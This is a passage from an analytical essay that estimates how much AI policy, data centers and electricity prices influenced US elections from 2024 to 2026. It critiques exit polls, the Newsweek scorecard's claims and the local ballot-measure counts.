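Until someone runs that experiment, arithmetic can at least show what it would take for AI to affect a result. The numbers here are invented. In a House race with 300,000 voters, 4% would let AI policy override their party. Half of them see a difference between the candidates on AI, and those who do split 80 to 20 in favor of the candidate who wants more regulation:

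0.04 × 0.5 × (0.80 − 0.20) = 0.012, or 1.2% of the electorate

That means 6,000 people base their vote on AI, 4,800 for one candidate and 1,200 for the other, a margin of 3,600 votes. The effect on the result depends on how they would have voted otherwise. AI shifts the overall margin by the full 1.2 points if party loyalty alone would have split them evenly, and not at all if it would have split them 80 to 20 anyway.

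| Input changed | New value | Shift in the overall margin |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 4%, half, 80–20, even split without AI | 1.2 points |
| Voters who would let AI override party | 1% | 0.3 points |
| Voters who would let AI override party | 8% | 2.4 points |
| Share of them who see a difference | 10% | 0.24 points |
| Share of them who see a difference | 100% | 2.4 points |
| Their split on AI | 60–40 | 0.4 points |
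| Their split on AI | 95–5 | 1.8 points |
| How they would have split without AI | 65–35 for the same candidate | 0.6 points |
| How they would have split without AI | 80–20 for the same candidate | 0 points |

The example assumes that the same people vote either way and that the candidate's position on AI loses no votes elsewhere. It also assumes that the position doesn't attract a lot of hostile advertising, which is optimistic in 2026.

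Vote-switching polls help estimate only one of these inputs, the split on AI. The AI Policy Institute's poll found a 76 to 24 split, close to the invented 80 to 20, but among all voters rather than the few who would act on the issue. Treating that result as a forecast of a 52-point landslide assumes that every voter sees a difference between the candidates on AI and lets it override everything else.

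The 4% matches the share who named AI as the first or second biggest issue in Echelon's June 2026 poll, but some of those people would never leave their party, and others who didn't name AI might. The share who see a difference between the parties on AI is the hardest to guess. Battiston and colleagues suggest that parties may find it too early to commit to a position while AI's effects are so uncertain. If so, many voters will see no difference.

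In a primary, voters can choose a different candidate without leaving their party. Toscano and Stone thought Republicans who support preemption might be most vulnerable to primary challengers in red states. If 20% of 40,000 primary voters were willing to choose a candidate based on AI policy, and the other inputs stayed the same, the margin would shift by 6 points, or 2,400 votes.

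## AI in the elections of 2024 and 2025

AI policy played almost no part in the 2024 presidential campaign, although the two parties disagreed about it. In 2025, electricity prices and data centers became prominent issues in several state and local races, and some observers attributed Democratic victories to them. The evidence for this is weak in New Jersey and Virginia but stronger in Georgia.

### The presidential election of 2024

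In October 2023, President Biden signed an executive order requiring federal agencies to set standards for AI safety and to protect privacy, civil rights and workers. At a rally in Iowa that December, Trump promised to cancel the order on his first day back in office and to ban the use of AI to censor Americans, according to The Washington Times (2024). He revoked the order on January 20, 2025, the day he took office.

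Voters who cared about AI rules therefore had a real choice, but the parties did little to tell them so. The Republican Party (2024) gave AI 37 words in its platform, between passages on cryptocurrency and space. It promised to repeal Biden's order and to support AI development "rooted in Free Speech and Human Flourishing". None of the platform's 20 opening promises mentioned AI, though one covered electric vehicles and another women's sports. In his acceptance speech at the party's convention, Trump did not explain what "human flourishing" meant for AI, as the Center for AI Policy's *How to Advance 'Human Flourishing' in the GOP's Approach to AI* (2024) pointed out.

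The Democratic National Committee (2024) wrote more about AI, in a section near the end of its platform, after the opioid epidemic and mental health. The platform promised to give workers a say in how employers use AI, ban voice impersonations, and fund the AI Safety Institute, a government body, to develop tests for dangerous AI capabilities. That last promise is the closest either platform came to addressing concern about catastrophic risk.

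Miller and Iyer (2024), in *US Election*, compared the two platforms and thought technology policy was unlikely to sway many votes. They reported a July 2024 poll of 1,161 voters in which 61% wanted the government to do more to regulate AI and 8% wanted less regulation. Among Republicans, 52% wanted more, while Trump was promising to repeal the main federal policy on AI. There is no sign that this promise hurt his campaign.

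Vice President Kamala Harris, the Democratic nominee, talked about AI in her biggest speeches in terms of competition with China. At her party's convention she promised that the United States would lead the world on "space and artificial intelligence", as GZERO Media reported. In the September debate she accused Trump of letting China buy American chips and called for investment "to win the race on AI", according to Fortune (2024). The moderators did not ask about AI. Voters worried about losing a job to AI, or about losing control of it, could not have used these remarks to choose between the candidates.

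Battiston and colleagues measured how much attention politicians gave to AI. They used lists of keywords to sort Facebook posts by Trump, Biden and Harris from 2020 onward, along with both parties' 2024 platforms, into topics. AI and automation made up only a small part of the posts and of the platforms. The method probably misses some mentions, because it assigns each post to whichever topic has the most matching words. A post about factory jobs that mentions AI once would count as a post about jobs. The posts also go back almost three years before ChatGPT appeared, which lowers the average, but AI was scarce in the 2024 platforms too.

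Many people were worried about AI, so the politicians were not reflecting a lack of public concern. Battiston and colleagues surveyed Americans, Germans and Italians in the four weeks before the 2024 election. Among those who had not read any of the study's political messages, 66% expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, and 64% wanted politicians to intervene on AI and automation. In a follow-up survey around the turn of the year, about a quarter of respondents said they had looked up a political leader's position on these subjects. That share seems high, and people who had recently answered a long questionnaire about AI were more likely than most to look.

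The two big surveys of people who voted in 2024 can't show how many had AI in mind, because neither listed it as an issue. The television networks' exit poll offered five choices for the most important issue: democracy, the economy, abortion, immigration and foreign policy. AP VoteCast, the Associated Press's survey of the electorate, had a longer list. Probably few voters would have picked AI. Fortune (2024) wrote in July 2024 that AI had become a popular topic of discussion but not a top concern for voters, and hardly anyone chose it even in the polls of 2026.

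Much of the coverage of AI in the 2024 election was about its use as a campaign tool, such as the automated phone calls that imitated Biden's voice before the New Hampshire primary. Such fakes are a reasonable worry, and the Democrats proposed a ban on voice impersonations in response. But a fake recording can be about any subject, so its use in a campaign doesn't mean that the candidates are arguing over AI policy.

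### National elections elsewhere

The pattern was similar in Germany, which voted in February 2025. Battiston and colleagues applied the same method to the manifestos of the two main parties, the Social Democrats and the Christian Democrats, and to their leaders' Facebook posts, and again found little about AI and automation. Leaders of other large German parties, including the far-right Alternative for Germany, did not emphasize the subject either, even though a party outside the mainstream could have gained the most from taking up a neglected worry about jobs. In Britain, Labour promised in its 2024 manifesto to introduce binding regulation for the few companies developing the most powerful AI models, and it won the election. But the promise is poor evidence that the parties competed over AI or that voters noticed.

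### New Jersey and the electricity bill

Data centers became an issue in American campaigns in 2025 mainly because of electricity prices. In New Jersey, bills rose by an average of 20% in June after an annual wholesale power auction, according to Community News' *Sherrill elected NJ’s first Democratic woman governor*. Mikie Sherrill, the Democratic candidate for governor, promised to declare a state of emergency on her first day and freeze utility rates. Her Republican opponent, Jack Ciattarelli, wanted more natural gas and nuclear power. Sherrill repeated her promise in television ads and at rallies across the state, according to WHYY's *Democrat Mikie Sherrill prevails over Republican Jack Ciattarelli*. She won by 13 points.

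Niquette and Cook (2025) wrote in *AI is powering Trump's economy, but American voters are getting worried* that the link between data centers and household bills "helped Democrats score major wins" in New Jersey and Virginia.

The exit poll gives that claim little support. The research firm SSRS conducted it for the major networks and the Associated Press, and Fox News (2025) published the results. The poll asked 1,433 New Jersey voters about electricity costs where they lived. The last column below multiplies each group's share of the electorate by Sherrill's lead in that group to show how much the group added to her overall margin.

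| Electricity costs where the voter lives | Share of voters | Sherrill | Ciattarelli | Added to Sherrill's margin |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A major problem | 58% | 48% | 51% | −1.7 points |
| A minor problem | 29% | 68% | 32% | +10.4 points |
| Not a problem | 12% | 67% | 32% | +4.2 points |

The three contributions total 12.9 points, almost exactly her winning margin. All of it came from people who did not consider electricity costs a major problem.

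CBS News (2025) reported that Ciattarelli won the largest group, while Guskin and Oppenheim (2025), in *ABC News exit poll analysis*, wrote that it split roughly evenly. The second description is safer because the poll can't show who was ahead. The group contains about 830 respondents, and a lead in a sample of that size can easily be off by seven points.

The even split doesn't prove that Sherrill's promise failed. New Jersey already had a Democratic governor, Phil Murphy, and voters unhappy with conditions in the state tended to vote Republican. Ciattarelli won 57% of those who said the state's economy was doing badly and 56% of those who called political corruption a major problem. Voters angry about their electricity bills might have backed him by a similar margin if Sherrill had promised them nothing. Republicans may also have been more willing to complain about costs under a Democratic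 governor, and the promise may have changed few votes.

The table shows how large the effect must have been for the issue to decide the race. Voters who did not call electricity a major problem gave Sherrill a lead equal to 14.6% of the whole electorate. To erase that lead, she would have had to trail by about 25 points, or roughly 37% to 62%, among voters who did call it a major problem. If the promise affected only this second group, it must have won over about 11 in every 100 of them to change the winner. That would be a very large effect for one promise in a race where most voters had a party they usually supported. A gain of two or three in every 100 is more plausible, and it would have added only two to four points to her margin.

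Trump was a more obvious influence. In the exit poll, 41% said opposing him was one reason for their vote, and 97% of them chose Sherrill. Many were Democrats who would have voted for her anyway, so this doesn't measure Trump's effect either. But her side clearly thought he mattered, since 59% of the money spent on television ads supporting her went to ads that named him, according to Pluribus News. The Rutgers-Eagleton Poll's *Sherrill and Ciattarelli Are in Close Race for New Jersey Governor* (2025) found that two weeks before the election, half of voters called Trump a major factor and the candidates were about even on economic issues. If the promise to freeze rates had given Sherrill a large advantage on the economy, it had not shown up by then.

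A survey of 602 voters for the progressive group Groundwork Action also found that Trump was central to the race. *New Jersey exit poll results find Trump and affordability dominate* (Owens, Garin and Davenport, 2025) attributed Sherrill's victory largely to opposition to his economic agenda and to her approach to the cost of living. Clint Andrews, a Rutgers University researcher, called the contest "the affordability election" and electricity "a subset of that" in the Rutgers Bloustein School's *Energy prices jolt Democratic victories* (2025).

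Voters who chose a candidate because of electricity costs may have blamed the utility, the governor or Trump's opposition to offshore wind farms rather than data centers. None of the published New Jersey questions mentioned AI.

### Virginia and Georgia

Virginia has the largest concentration of data centers in the world. The Democratic candidate for governor, Abigail Spanberger, promised to protect households from the higher power prices that data centers cause, and won by about 15 points. But Virginia has many federal workers, and the Trump administration had spent the year cutting the federal government. In a poll reported by Guskin and Oppenheim, about 6 in 10 Virginia voters said the cuts had affected their family's finances, and those voters favored Spanberger by more than two to one. Nearly half of voters named the economy as the state's most important issue, and she led among them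 by more than 20 points. The poll can't show how many of them had electricity bills in mind.

Georgia's Public Service Commission election in November 2025 was a more direct test. The commission decides how much Georgia Power, the state's main electric utility, can charge, so campaigns for its seats are mostly about energy. The all-Republican commission had approved a series of rate increases. Two Democrats, Alicia Johnson and Peter Hubbard, unseated Republican commissioners, each winning more than 60% of the vote.

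The size of those victories is hard to explain by a good year for Democrats alone. Harris had won New Jersey and Virginia by about 6 points each in 2024, and the Democratic margin grew by about 7 points in New Jersey and 9 in Virginia. In Georgia, which Trump had won by 2 points, the margin shifted toward Democrats by more than 20. Part of the difference probably came from turnout, since heavily Democratic Atlanta was electing its mayor on the same day, while many rural Republicans had nothing else to vote on. Voters are also less loyal to their party in commission races than in races for governor. Still, the gap is large enough that anger over bills probably moved a substantial number of votes.

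The role of data centers is less clear. Much of the increase already on Georgians' bills went toward the Vogtle nuclear plant, which had run far over budget. Data centers came up in the campaign mostly as a reason bills might rise again, since Georgia Power wanted to build much more capacity to supply them. The results are good evidence that electricity prices can lose a politician an election, but they are much weaker evidence about opposition to data centers and no evidence about other worries over AI.

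### Races fought over data centers

A few smaller contests were about data centers themselves. In a Virginia House of Delegates district covering parts of Loudoun and Fauquier counties, the Democrat John McAuliff made the spread of data centers a main theme of his campaign and narrowly beat the Republican incumbent, Geary Higgins, who had won the seat in 2023. The issue may have helped McAuliff, but he needed only a modest improvement on the previous Democrat's result, and the statewide swing might have been enough. Democrats gained 13 seats in the chamber that day, and most of their winners had not built their campaigns around data centers. Testing whether the issue helped him would require comparing his gain with the gains of Democrats in similar districts who campaigned on other things.

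In Lordstown, a village in northeast Ohio, a developer wanted to build a $3.6 billion data center that would create 120 permanent jobs. The council was trying to block large data centers over power costs, water use and pollution. Mayor Jackie Woodward told Niquette and Cook that four council elections in November 2025 depended on whether the candidates opposed such projects. This is one official's judgment, but it is plausible because voters in a village election may know the proposed site, the candidates have to take a position on it, and the council has little control over national issues such as inflation.

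Politicians reacted to the 2025 results before anyone had established what caused them. According to Niquette and Cook, the Trump administration stepped up its efforts to show that it was increasing the power supply and lowering prices. One Trump adviser told them that Republican governors were the party leaders most worried about a backlash against AI, and that the governors worried more about electricity bills than about white-collar jobs. The White House kept its position on AI rules, and Trump signed his order against state AI regulation five weeks after the election.

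## How AI and data centers figured in votes for Congress in 2026

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026, and within a day commentators were arguing about how much data centers had helped them. In the television networks' exit poll, more than half of voters called AI data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote. In a post-election survey by the Republican polling firm Cygnal, 1% said AI had driven their vote. Both results can be accurate, though they seem to conflict, and neither shows how many votes the issue changed.

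### More than half of voters, or one in a hundred

The exit poll used a *factor question*, which asks voters to rate how large a factor one issue was in their vote. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that data centers were a major factor for over half of voters but "not the most crucial issue". Reason added the "crucial" and "major" answers together and reported that a majority had called data centers "a top issue". That overstates the result, because a voter can have six major factors and rank data centers sixth.

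Cygnal asked what drove people's votes. Its chief executive, Brent Buchanan, said a week after the election that AI was "literally the bottom option", so respondents apparently chose from a list. Mills, who reported the remark, doesn't give the question's wording, the sample size or the other options. Even so, 1% is close to what pollsters of all kinds had found before the election when they asked people to pick a single issue.

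| | Exit poll | Cygnal survey |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pollster | SSRS, for the television networks and the Associated Press | Cygnal, a Republican firm |
| Date | October 19 to November 3, 2026 | After the election |
| Sample | About 79,500 in the whole poll | Not reported |
| Subject | AI data centers as a factor in the vote | What drove the vote |
| Answers offered | Included "crucial" and "major" | A list of options, including AI |
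| Result | More than half said crucial or major | 1% said AI |

Both surveys would be right if 55 of every 100 voters called data centers a major factor and only one of those 55 put AI above everything else. For example, a retired teacher in Ohio might be angry about her grocery bills, dislike the president, and have been to two meetings about a data center planned outside her town. She could call data centers a major factor when asked about them by name, but pick the cost of living when asked what drove her vote.

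The wording of Cygnal's option may widen the gap further. Someone who objects to a data center's noise and water use might not think of that as a worry about "AI," and so might not choose the option even if the data center mattered a great deal to them.

The AP Voter Poll can't confirm the CBS News exit poll, because both report the same set of interviews. The networks and the Associated Press combined their separate operations into one in 2026, according to SSRS (2026), the firm that runs the survey. The news organizations had also shared a questionnaire the year before, according to SSRS's methods statement (2025). PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026) describes the 2026 survey as covering about 80,000 voters in all 50 states.

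The poll's large sample gives it a margin of error of only 0.6 percentage points (Mesa, 2026, *How Republicans got swept away by the blue tsunami in six charts*). But a large sample can't show how many of the people who called data centers a major factor would have voted differently if data centers hadn't been an issue.

### How opponents of data centers voted

CBS News found that large majorities opposed a data center being built in their community, both nationally and in every closely fought Senate race. Most of those opposed voted for Democrats, and CBS News concluded that the issue helped Democratic candidates. Most Republicans also opposed a local data center but still voted mainly for Republican candidates.

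That pattern could appear even if data centers changed no votes. In a hypothetical group of 100 voters, 55 will vote Democratic and 45 Republican regardless of data centers. Eighty percent of the Democratic voters and 60% of the Republican voters oppose data centers. That makes 71 opponents, of whom 44, or 62%, vote Democratic. Among the other 29 voters, only 11, or 38%, vote Democratic.

Party loyalty may also have shaped people's opinions of data centers. *Democrats drive voter opposition to data centers, POLITICO Poll finds* (Long and Blaeser, 2026) reported in July that attitudes had become more negative and more divided by party over six months. *Data center popularity low across the political spectrum* (Parks, 2026) described opposition to nearby construction as rising among voters of all political leanings, led by Democrats. Some Democrats who already supported the party may have turned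 against data centers because its politicians did. A single poll taken at the time of the vote can't distinguish them from people who chose a Democrat because of a data center.

The Republicans who opposed data centers are more informative, because their opinion on this issue pulled them away from their party. Most of them stayed. Mesa reports that 44% of the 2026 electorate said they had voted for Trump in 2024, and that 7% of those people chose a Democrat for the House this time:

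0.44 × 0.07 = 0.031, or 3.1% of the electorate

This is roughly the number of Trump voters who moved to a Democrat for any reason, including prices, the war and Trump himself. If all of them would otherwise have voted Republican, they shifted the national margin by about 6 points. If data centers were the deciding reason for one in five of them, which is a guess, the issue shifted the margin by 1.2 points. That is far too little to explain the Democratic victory, but it could decide a close Senate race. The 3.1% may be somewhat low, since people who regret voting for Trump don't always tell pollsters they did.

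Turnout was the other large source of change. Trump won the popular vote in 2024, yet people who had voted for Kamala Harris outnumbered Trump voters in the 2026 electorate by 49% to 44%. Anger about data centers may have contributed by keeping some Republicans at home or drawing in new voters. About 4% of 2026 voters had sat out the 2024 presidential race, and 70% of them chose Democrats. But people may have stayed home for other reasons. John Boyd Jr., founder of the National Black Farmers Association, told Mesa that many white farmers stayed home because they were upset with Trump, after one of the worst farming years of Boyd's career.

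None of the exit-poll results at the center of this dispute measured concern about catastrophic risk from AI. Voters could have called data centers a crucial factor because they feared losing control of advanced AI or because they feared losing water pressure. Accounts from the campaign suggest that other feelings about AI did affect how people saw the buildings. Participants in Buchanan's focus groups called data centers "soulless" places where "nobody actually works", and some wondered whether the facilities would expand surveillance. Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns in Texas and Michigan, met young union members who were worried about the careers they had just started. He thought voters were angry less about any one use of AI than about a world that felt increasingly out of their control. These accounts of worries about privacy, work and the pace of change are political consultants'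 impressions, and they don't show how many voters shared those worries.

### The defeated Republicans

Newsweek compared lawmakers' records on AI with their election results. Its AI Policy Scorecard had rated every member of Congress from 1 (AI skeptic) to 5 (AI booster), based on votes and public statements about safety, jobs, regulation, national security and data centers. When Newsweek published its analysis on November 4, it counted 15 House Republicans who had lost, 13 of whom (87%) were boosters. It concluded that the lawmakers most in favor of speeding up AI were the most likely to lose.

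To support that conclusion, Newsweek would also need the share of boosters among the Republicans who won, which it didn't give. Suppose 180 House Republicans ran again, of whom 156 were boosters and 24 were not. If 13 boosters and two of the others lost, both groups would have lost 8.3% of their members, and boosters would be 87% of the losers only because they were 87% of the candidates.

Newsweek reported that Republicans in Congress averaged 3.64 on data centers, which it calls "Lean Booster", while Democrats averaged 1.97. So a typical Republican who lost would probably have had a favorable record on data centers even if the losers had been chosen at random. But we can't tell from the average how many Republicans were boosters. It would be 3.64 if every Republican leaned slightly that way, or if about a third scored 5 and the rest scored a neutral 3. The booster label also appears to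 cover all five subjects, and the parties' averages were close together on the other four.

The actual share isn't available, so the table uses a range of possible values. For each, it gives the probability that at least 13 of 15 losers would be boosters if a candidate's rating had nothing to do with losing.

| Boosters among all House Republicans who ran | Chance of at least 13 boosters among 15 losers |
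| --- | --- |
| 50% | 0.4% |
| 60% | 3% |
| 70% | 13% |
| 80% | 40% |
| 90% | 82% |

Newsweek's finding would be striking if only half of the candidates were boosters, but it would show almost nothing if four in five were. Newsweek has the ratings and the results, so it could settle this part of the question quickly.

Even a real difference between winners and losers might not be due to AI, because the national swing to Democrats was so large. Mesa compared the 2024 and 2026 exit polls and found that voters without college degrees moved 11 points toward Democrats and college graduates moved 17. These are estimates, because the two polls used different methods, but it seems safe to assume an overall swing of more than ten points. The 13 boosters include Gabe Evans of Colorado, Mariannette Miller-Meeks of Iowa, and Rob Bresnahan, Ryan Mackenzie and Scott Perry of Pennsylvania, who each won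 by less than two points in 2024. They would have lost to a swing of that size whatever their views on AI.

The fair comparison is with Republicans who kept their seats in similar districts. If members in competitive seats supported AI more than members in safe ones, AI supporters would lose more often even if no voter knew their position. Newsweek's count was also early. By the Friday after the election, Democrats had gained at least 43 House seats, some of them presumably open, and 21 races were still undecided.

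The Senate figures are weaker still. Newsweek writes that two of five defeated Republican senators, "or 60 percent", had booster scores. Two of five is 40%, and Newsweek seems to have reached 60% by adding Senator Graham of South Carolina because she received money from the AI industry. One of the two boosters it names, Ashley Hinson of Iowa, was a House member running for an open Senate seat, not a defeated senator. The other, Jon Husted of Ohio, had sponsored a bill to stop households and small businesses from paying for grid upgrades that data centers require. The bill failed and Husted lost, so either voters didn't give him credit for it or they voted on other issues.

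### The argument over a "data center election"

Those who credit data centers with a large role rely on more than the exit poll. Mansoor (2026), in *Blue Tsunami’s Clearest Takeaway*, presents the results as voters fighting back against "tech oligarchs" through both candidates and local ballot measures. Chow makes the more modest claim that anger over data centers helped Democrats win, and Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026) agrees. Democrats also ended long periods of Republican control of the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia. PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026) notes that all three states are data center hot spots and that the winners had taken a hard line on the facilities.

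Aronoff (2026), in *Did Data Centers Make the Difference for Democrats?*, points to an unexpected Democratic win in New Jersey's 2nd congressional district. This is a better example than most because the national swing doesn't easily explain it. Republicans won the seat by about 17 points in 2024, so an average swing would have left the Democrat just short of winning. Something else probably contributed, and a fight over data centers is a plausible explanation. Another is the shift among Latino voters, a sizable minority in the district, who moved 21 points toward Democrats nationally. District results also vary around the national swing by several points for purely local reasons, such as the quality of the candidates.

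Reason, which supports data centers and regretted their defeat, makes the fullest case that the issue hurt Republicans. It argues that public opinion turned against data centers unusually quickly and that Trump was perhaps the only national politician still praising them. In August he had written that the only reason for communities to refuse data centers was "if they want to end up being backwards and poor". Reason argues that voters punished him and his party for this, but concedes that it would be "silly" to credit such a lopsided result to one issue when Trump and the Republicans were unpopular on nearly everything.

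Before election day, skeptics cited the NBC News poll in which 3% chose AI data centers as the country's most important issue, and campaign operatives from both parties told the New York Post that attacks on data centers were not working well. After the vote, an analysis of advertising suggested that Democrats whose ads featured data centers tended to do worse than those whose ads didn't. Reason replies that almost every candidate had turned against data centers by then, which made it hard for a Democrat to stand out by opposing them.

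That reply is a problem for Reason's own argument, because voters had little reason to choose between two candidates over data centers if both opposed them. The issue could still have hurt Republicans if voters held them responsible for Trump's position instead of their own. This is quite possible, since 44% of voters said in the exit poll that they used their House vote to oppose Trump. But those voters had many complaints about him besides his enthusiasm for data centers. His approval rating was 37%, about two-thirds of voters thought his policies had made the economy worse, and around a third called the Iran war a crucial factor.

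Most rival explanations start from those figures. CBS News (2026) says in its main exit-poll report that the economic issues that carried Trump to victory in 2024 hurt his party in 2026. Mike Madrid, a Republican strategist, told Mesa that the result was "a massive rebuke of Donald Trump". *Inside the coalition that powered Democrats’ midterm victory* (Edwards-Levy, 2026) describes people who voted Democratic as united against the president but divided over which issues mattered most. If so, no single issue defined the election, and calling it an Iran election or a health care election would be open to the same objection as calling it an AI election.

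Some Democrats treat data centers as part of the economic argument. Larry Huynh, a consultant who works on AI issues, told Newsweek that the election was "about costs and corruption" and that data centers combined the two. In his account, their builders received tax breaks while residents paid higher electricity bills, so voters suspected that the companies had manipulated the system. NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge on data center* (2026) reports that Democrats had a 21-point lead on the subject among battleground voters in a poll for the group Climate Power. That lead fits Huynh's account, but it would also be expected if voters who had already settled on the Democrats preferred them on most issues.

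Reason and Huynh both say that data centers fed a wider anger about prices, but electricity bills may not be the main complaint. Spring polling described in the Salata Institute's *On data centers, local vibes matter more than electricity prices* (2026) found that people's support for a nearby data center depended most on whether they thought it would improve life in their community. Noise, traffic, jobs and pollution all affect that judgment. Analysts who treat all opposition to data centers as anger about prices will wrongly count people who object to the constant hum as cost-of-living voters.

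On this evidence, Democrats would very probably have won the House even if AI and data centers had not been an issue. The swing reached most large groups of voters, and the president was unpopular for reasons unrelated to AI. Data centers may have added a point or two for Democrats where residents were fighting over a particular project. Nobody has shown that they did, though the exit poll can't rule it out.

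### How researchers could test it

The simplest test would extend Newsweek's scorecard to every House Republican who ran, winners included. Researchers would then estimate:

Change in Democratic margin, 2024 to 2026 = a + b × AI rating + c × other influences

Researchers would estimate b, the extra swing against a Republican for each additional point on the AI scale. The other influences would include campaign spending, the challenger's experience, and the district's mix of education levels and ethnic groups. Researchers would also need to recalculate the 2024 results in states that had since redrawn their districts. Even a clear result would not prove that positions on AI caused the swing, because members who favor AI may differ from their colleagues in other ways that voters dislike, such as closeness to Trump.

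Comparing neighborhoods within one district avoids much of this problem, since everyone there chooses between the same two candidates. Suppose precincts near a proposed data center moved 17 points toward the Democrat between 2024 and 2026, while similar precincts farther away moved 13. The 4-point difference is an estimate of the project's effect in the nearby precincts. If a tenth of the district's voters live in those precincts, that comes to 0.4 points across the district.

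This comparison would work only if the two sets of precincts were alike. Developers look for cheap land and good power connections, so they often build in places whose politics differ from those of the nearest suburb. A researcher could check that votes in the two sets had shifted together in earlier elections, or use places where developers announced projects only after November 2026 as the comparison group. The method would miss any effect that data centers had on everyone equally. For example, it would not detect a Vermont voter who turned against Republicans after seeing news reports about data centers in Virginia.

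Identifying that voter would require interviewing the same people in 2025, before most campaigns took up the issue, and again after the midterms. If people who already opposed data centers in 2025 later moved toward Democrats more than others with the same party, income and opinion of Trump, the issue probably helped to move them. The timing would at least rule out that they had copied the opinion from the candidate they voted for in 2026. Interviewers could also ask separately about electricity bills, jobs, children and the loss of human control over AI, concerns that voters couldn't distinguish when answering the exit poll's question about data centers.

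## Local ballot measures on data centers

In a local ballot measure, unlike a race for Congress, voters decide a single question with no party labels beside the answers. The result can determine what a developer builds near their homes.

Ballot measures also let researchers avoid the unreliable method of asking people what influenced them. *Data Center Doldrums* (Lundry, 2026) describes a survey by the polling firm TrueDot.ai in which 57% said candidates' positions on data centers had influenced their vote "a lot" or "some". TrueDot first asked a random half of its sample whether those positions had any influence at all, and only 33% of that half gave one of those answers.

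A landslide against a data center in a ballot measure shows how many voters object but reveals little about how strongly, because they can reject it without giving up anything else they want. A lifelong Republican can vote against the data center and still vote for every Republican on the same ballot.

### The results of November 3, 2026

Opponents of data-center development won 40 of the 41 local contests that day, according to the election encyclopedia Ballotpedia. Bonatesta (2026) reports in *Voters favored limiting data center development in 40 of 41 local ballot measures* that voters approved 27 measures that limited or opposed development and rejected 13 that would have helped or endorsed it. Opponents lost only in Harwood, North Dakota.

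| What voters did | Measures | Where |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Approved a full ban | 5 | Ohio (3), California, Florida |
| Approved a partial ban, such as a size limit | 12 | Ohio (8), Kansas (3), Maine |
| Approved a six-month moratorium | 3 | Maine |
| Approved zoning rules that restrict where data centers can go | 2 | Ohio |
| Approved a requirement for a public vote on large projects | 2 | Ohio, Wisconsin |
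| Approved financial guarantees from developers | 1 | Ohio |
| Approved an advisory statement against data centers | 2 | Illinois |
| Rejected an advisory statement in favor | 7 | Illinois (5), New Jersey, Ohio |
| Rejected a change in permitted land use | 5 | Ohio (4), Nevada |
| Rejected terms for negotiating with a developer | 1 | Ohio |
| Rejected a review requirement for large developments | 1 | North Dakota |

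Nine of these votes were advisory and changed no law.

Other counts differ mainly in which measures they include. Lundry, who built a results tracker for the polling firm Redbud Consulting, counted 47 measures and 46 wins for the side favoring restrictions. Lundry and Bonatesta both count 21 measures in Ohio, but Lundry counts seven moratoriums in Maine and Bonatesta counts three, which explains most of the gap between their totals. McCauley (2026), in *Voters have decided on 47 measures related to data centers in 2026*, also reports 46 out of 47, but that is Ballotpedia's total for the year up to November 13, which includes the 41 November contests and six earlier ones.

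The campaigning news outlet More Perfect Union reported a third result. Slade, Stockton and colleagues (2026), in *The Midterms’ Biggest Loser is a Political Lesson*, write both that 44 of 47 measures passed and that all but one did, with eight still being counted. The 44 may come from an earlier stage of the count. "Passed" is also the wrong word, because opponents of data centers won 13 of these contests by defeating the measure.

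Lundry's tracker recorded about 260,000 votes, of which 73% were for restricting data centers. The median share across measures was 77%. Redbud Consulting's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) explains that the median gives a small village the same weight as a city. Slade and colleagues, like other news reports, give 77% as the share of all voters, apparently because they mistook the median for the overall share.

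The 260,000 figure also counts votes, so a resident of Wilmington, Ohio, could be counted up to four times. More than 100 million Americans voted in each of the previous two midterms, so well under 1% of the electorate took part in these contests. Lundry doesn't give turnout rates, and they would be hard to interpret because the same ballots included races for Congress. The number of voters ranged from 430 in Harwood to more than 10,000 in Morgan County, Illinois, where 88% voted for restrictions.

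Opponents did best when the question was concrete. They averaged 81% on advisory questions about whether residents wanted data centers and 79% on specific projects, but only 51% on five procedural measures that didn't mention data centers. Different towns voted on different questions, so differences between the towns may explain some of the gap. But a voter could plausibly reject a 500-acre project and have no strong opinion about a rule for reviewing projects.

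### What three of the measures would do

In February 2026, Wilmington's city council approved four rezonings covering about 546 acres of rural land so that a developer could build a $6 billion data center. Ballotpedia's *Data center-related ballot measures, 2026* reports that opponents submitted 1,529 signatures to force a referendum, which required 1,122 valid signatures, or 35% of the local turnout in the last election for governor. The developer's deal reportedly collapsed over the summer, but about 80% of voters still rejected each rezoning. The land keeps its previous zoning, so another developer would have to persuade the city to rezone it again.

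Issue 28 in Grove City, Ohio, requires a public vote on any development, including a data center, that would use more than 50 acres of land, 20 megawatts of power or half a million gallons of water a day. It also requires developers to meet standards for a project's impact on the community, but it does not ban any type of development. It passed with only 55% of the vote. Some residents who dislike data centers may not have wanted to hold an election over every large warehouse.

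Harwood's measure would have added steps to the approval of large industrial projects by requiring the city to obtain an independent technical review, hold a public hearing and publish written findings supported by "substantial" evidence (Greenwood, 2026, *North Dakota town bucks trend by voting in favor of data centers*). Voters rejected it by 325 to 105.

The result is weak evidence that Harwood wanted data centers, despite that headline. The measure would not have affected the data center that Applied Digital was already building there, and the ballot question didn't use the words "data center". The mayor opposed the measure, and the regional chamber of commerce helped pay for mailers against it, according to Minot Daily News' *Residents challenge narrative behind data center vote* (2026). Michael Swartz, who campaigned for the measure, complained that a rewritten ballot summary made it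 sound more burdensome. Swartz's side lost, but the mayor also objected to people treating the vote as a simple referendum on data centers.

### Votes before and after November

The year's first vote was in Port Washington, Wisconsin, in April. Residents voted 2,710 to 1,371 to require voter approval before the city creates a tax district worth more than $10 million. Cities use these districts to pay for a project's roads and pipes with the extra property tax the project later brings in. Route Fifty's *Data centers hit the ballot this year* (2026) called the measure the first of its kind, so there were probably few or no comparable votes in 2025.

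Voters in Monterey Park, California, followed in June with a ban that a future city council cannot overturn. The city council had voted unanimously to put it on the ballot, according to Fox Business' *California city votes to permanently ban data centers in first-of-its-kind measure*. Governing reported that the developer of a proposed data center withdrew in March and said it would stay out of the campaign, and that the measure had no formal opposition. The landslide is therefore weaker evidence of opposition to data centers than one won against a well-funded campaign would be.

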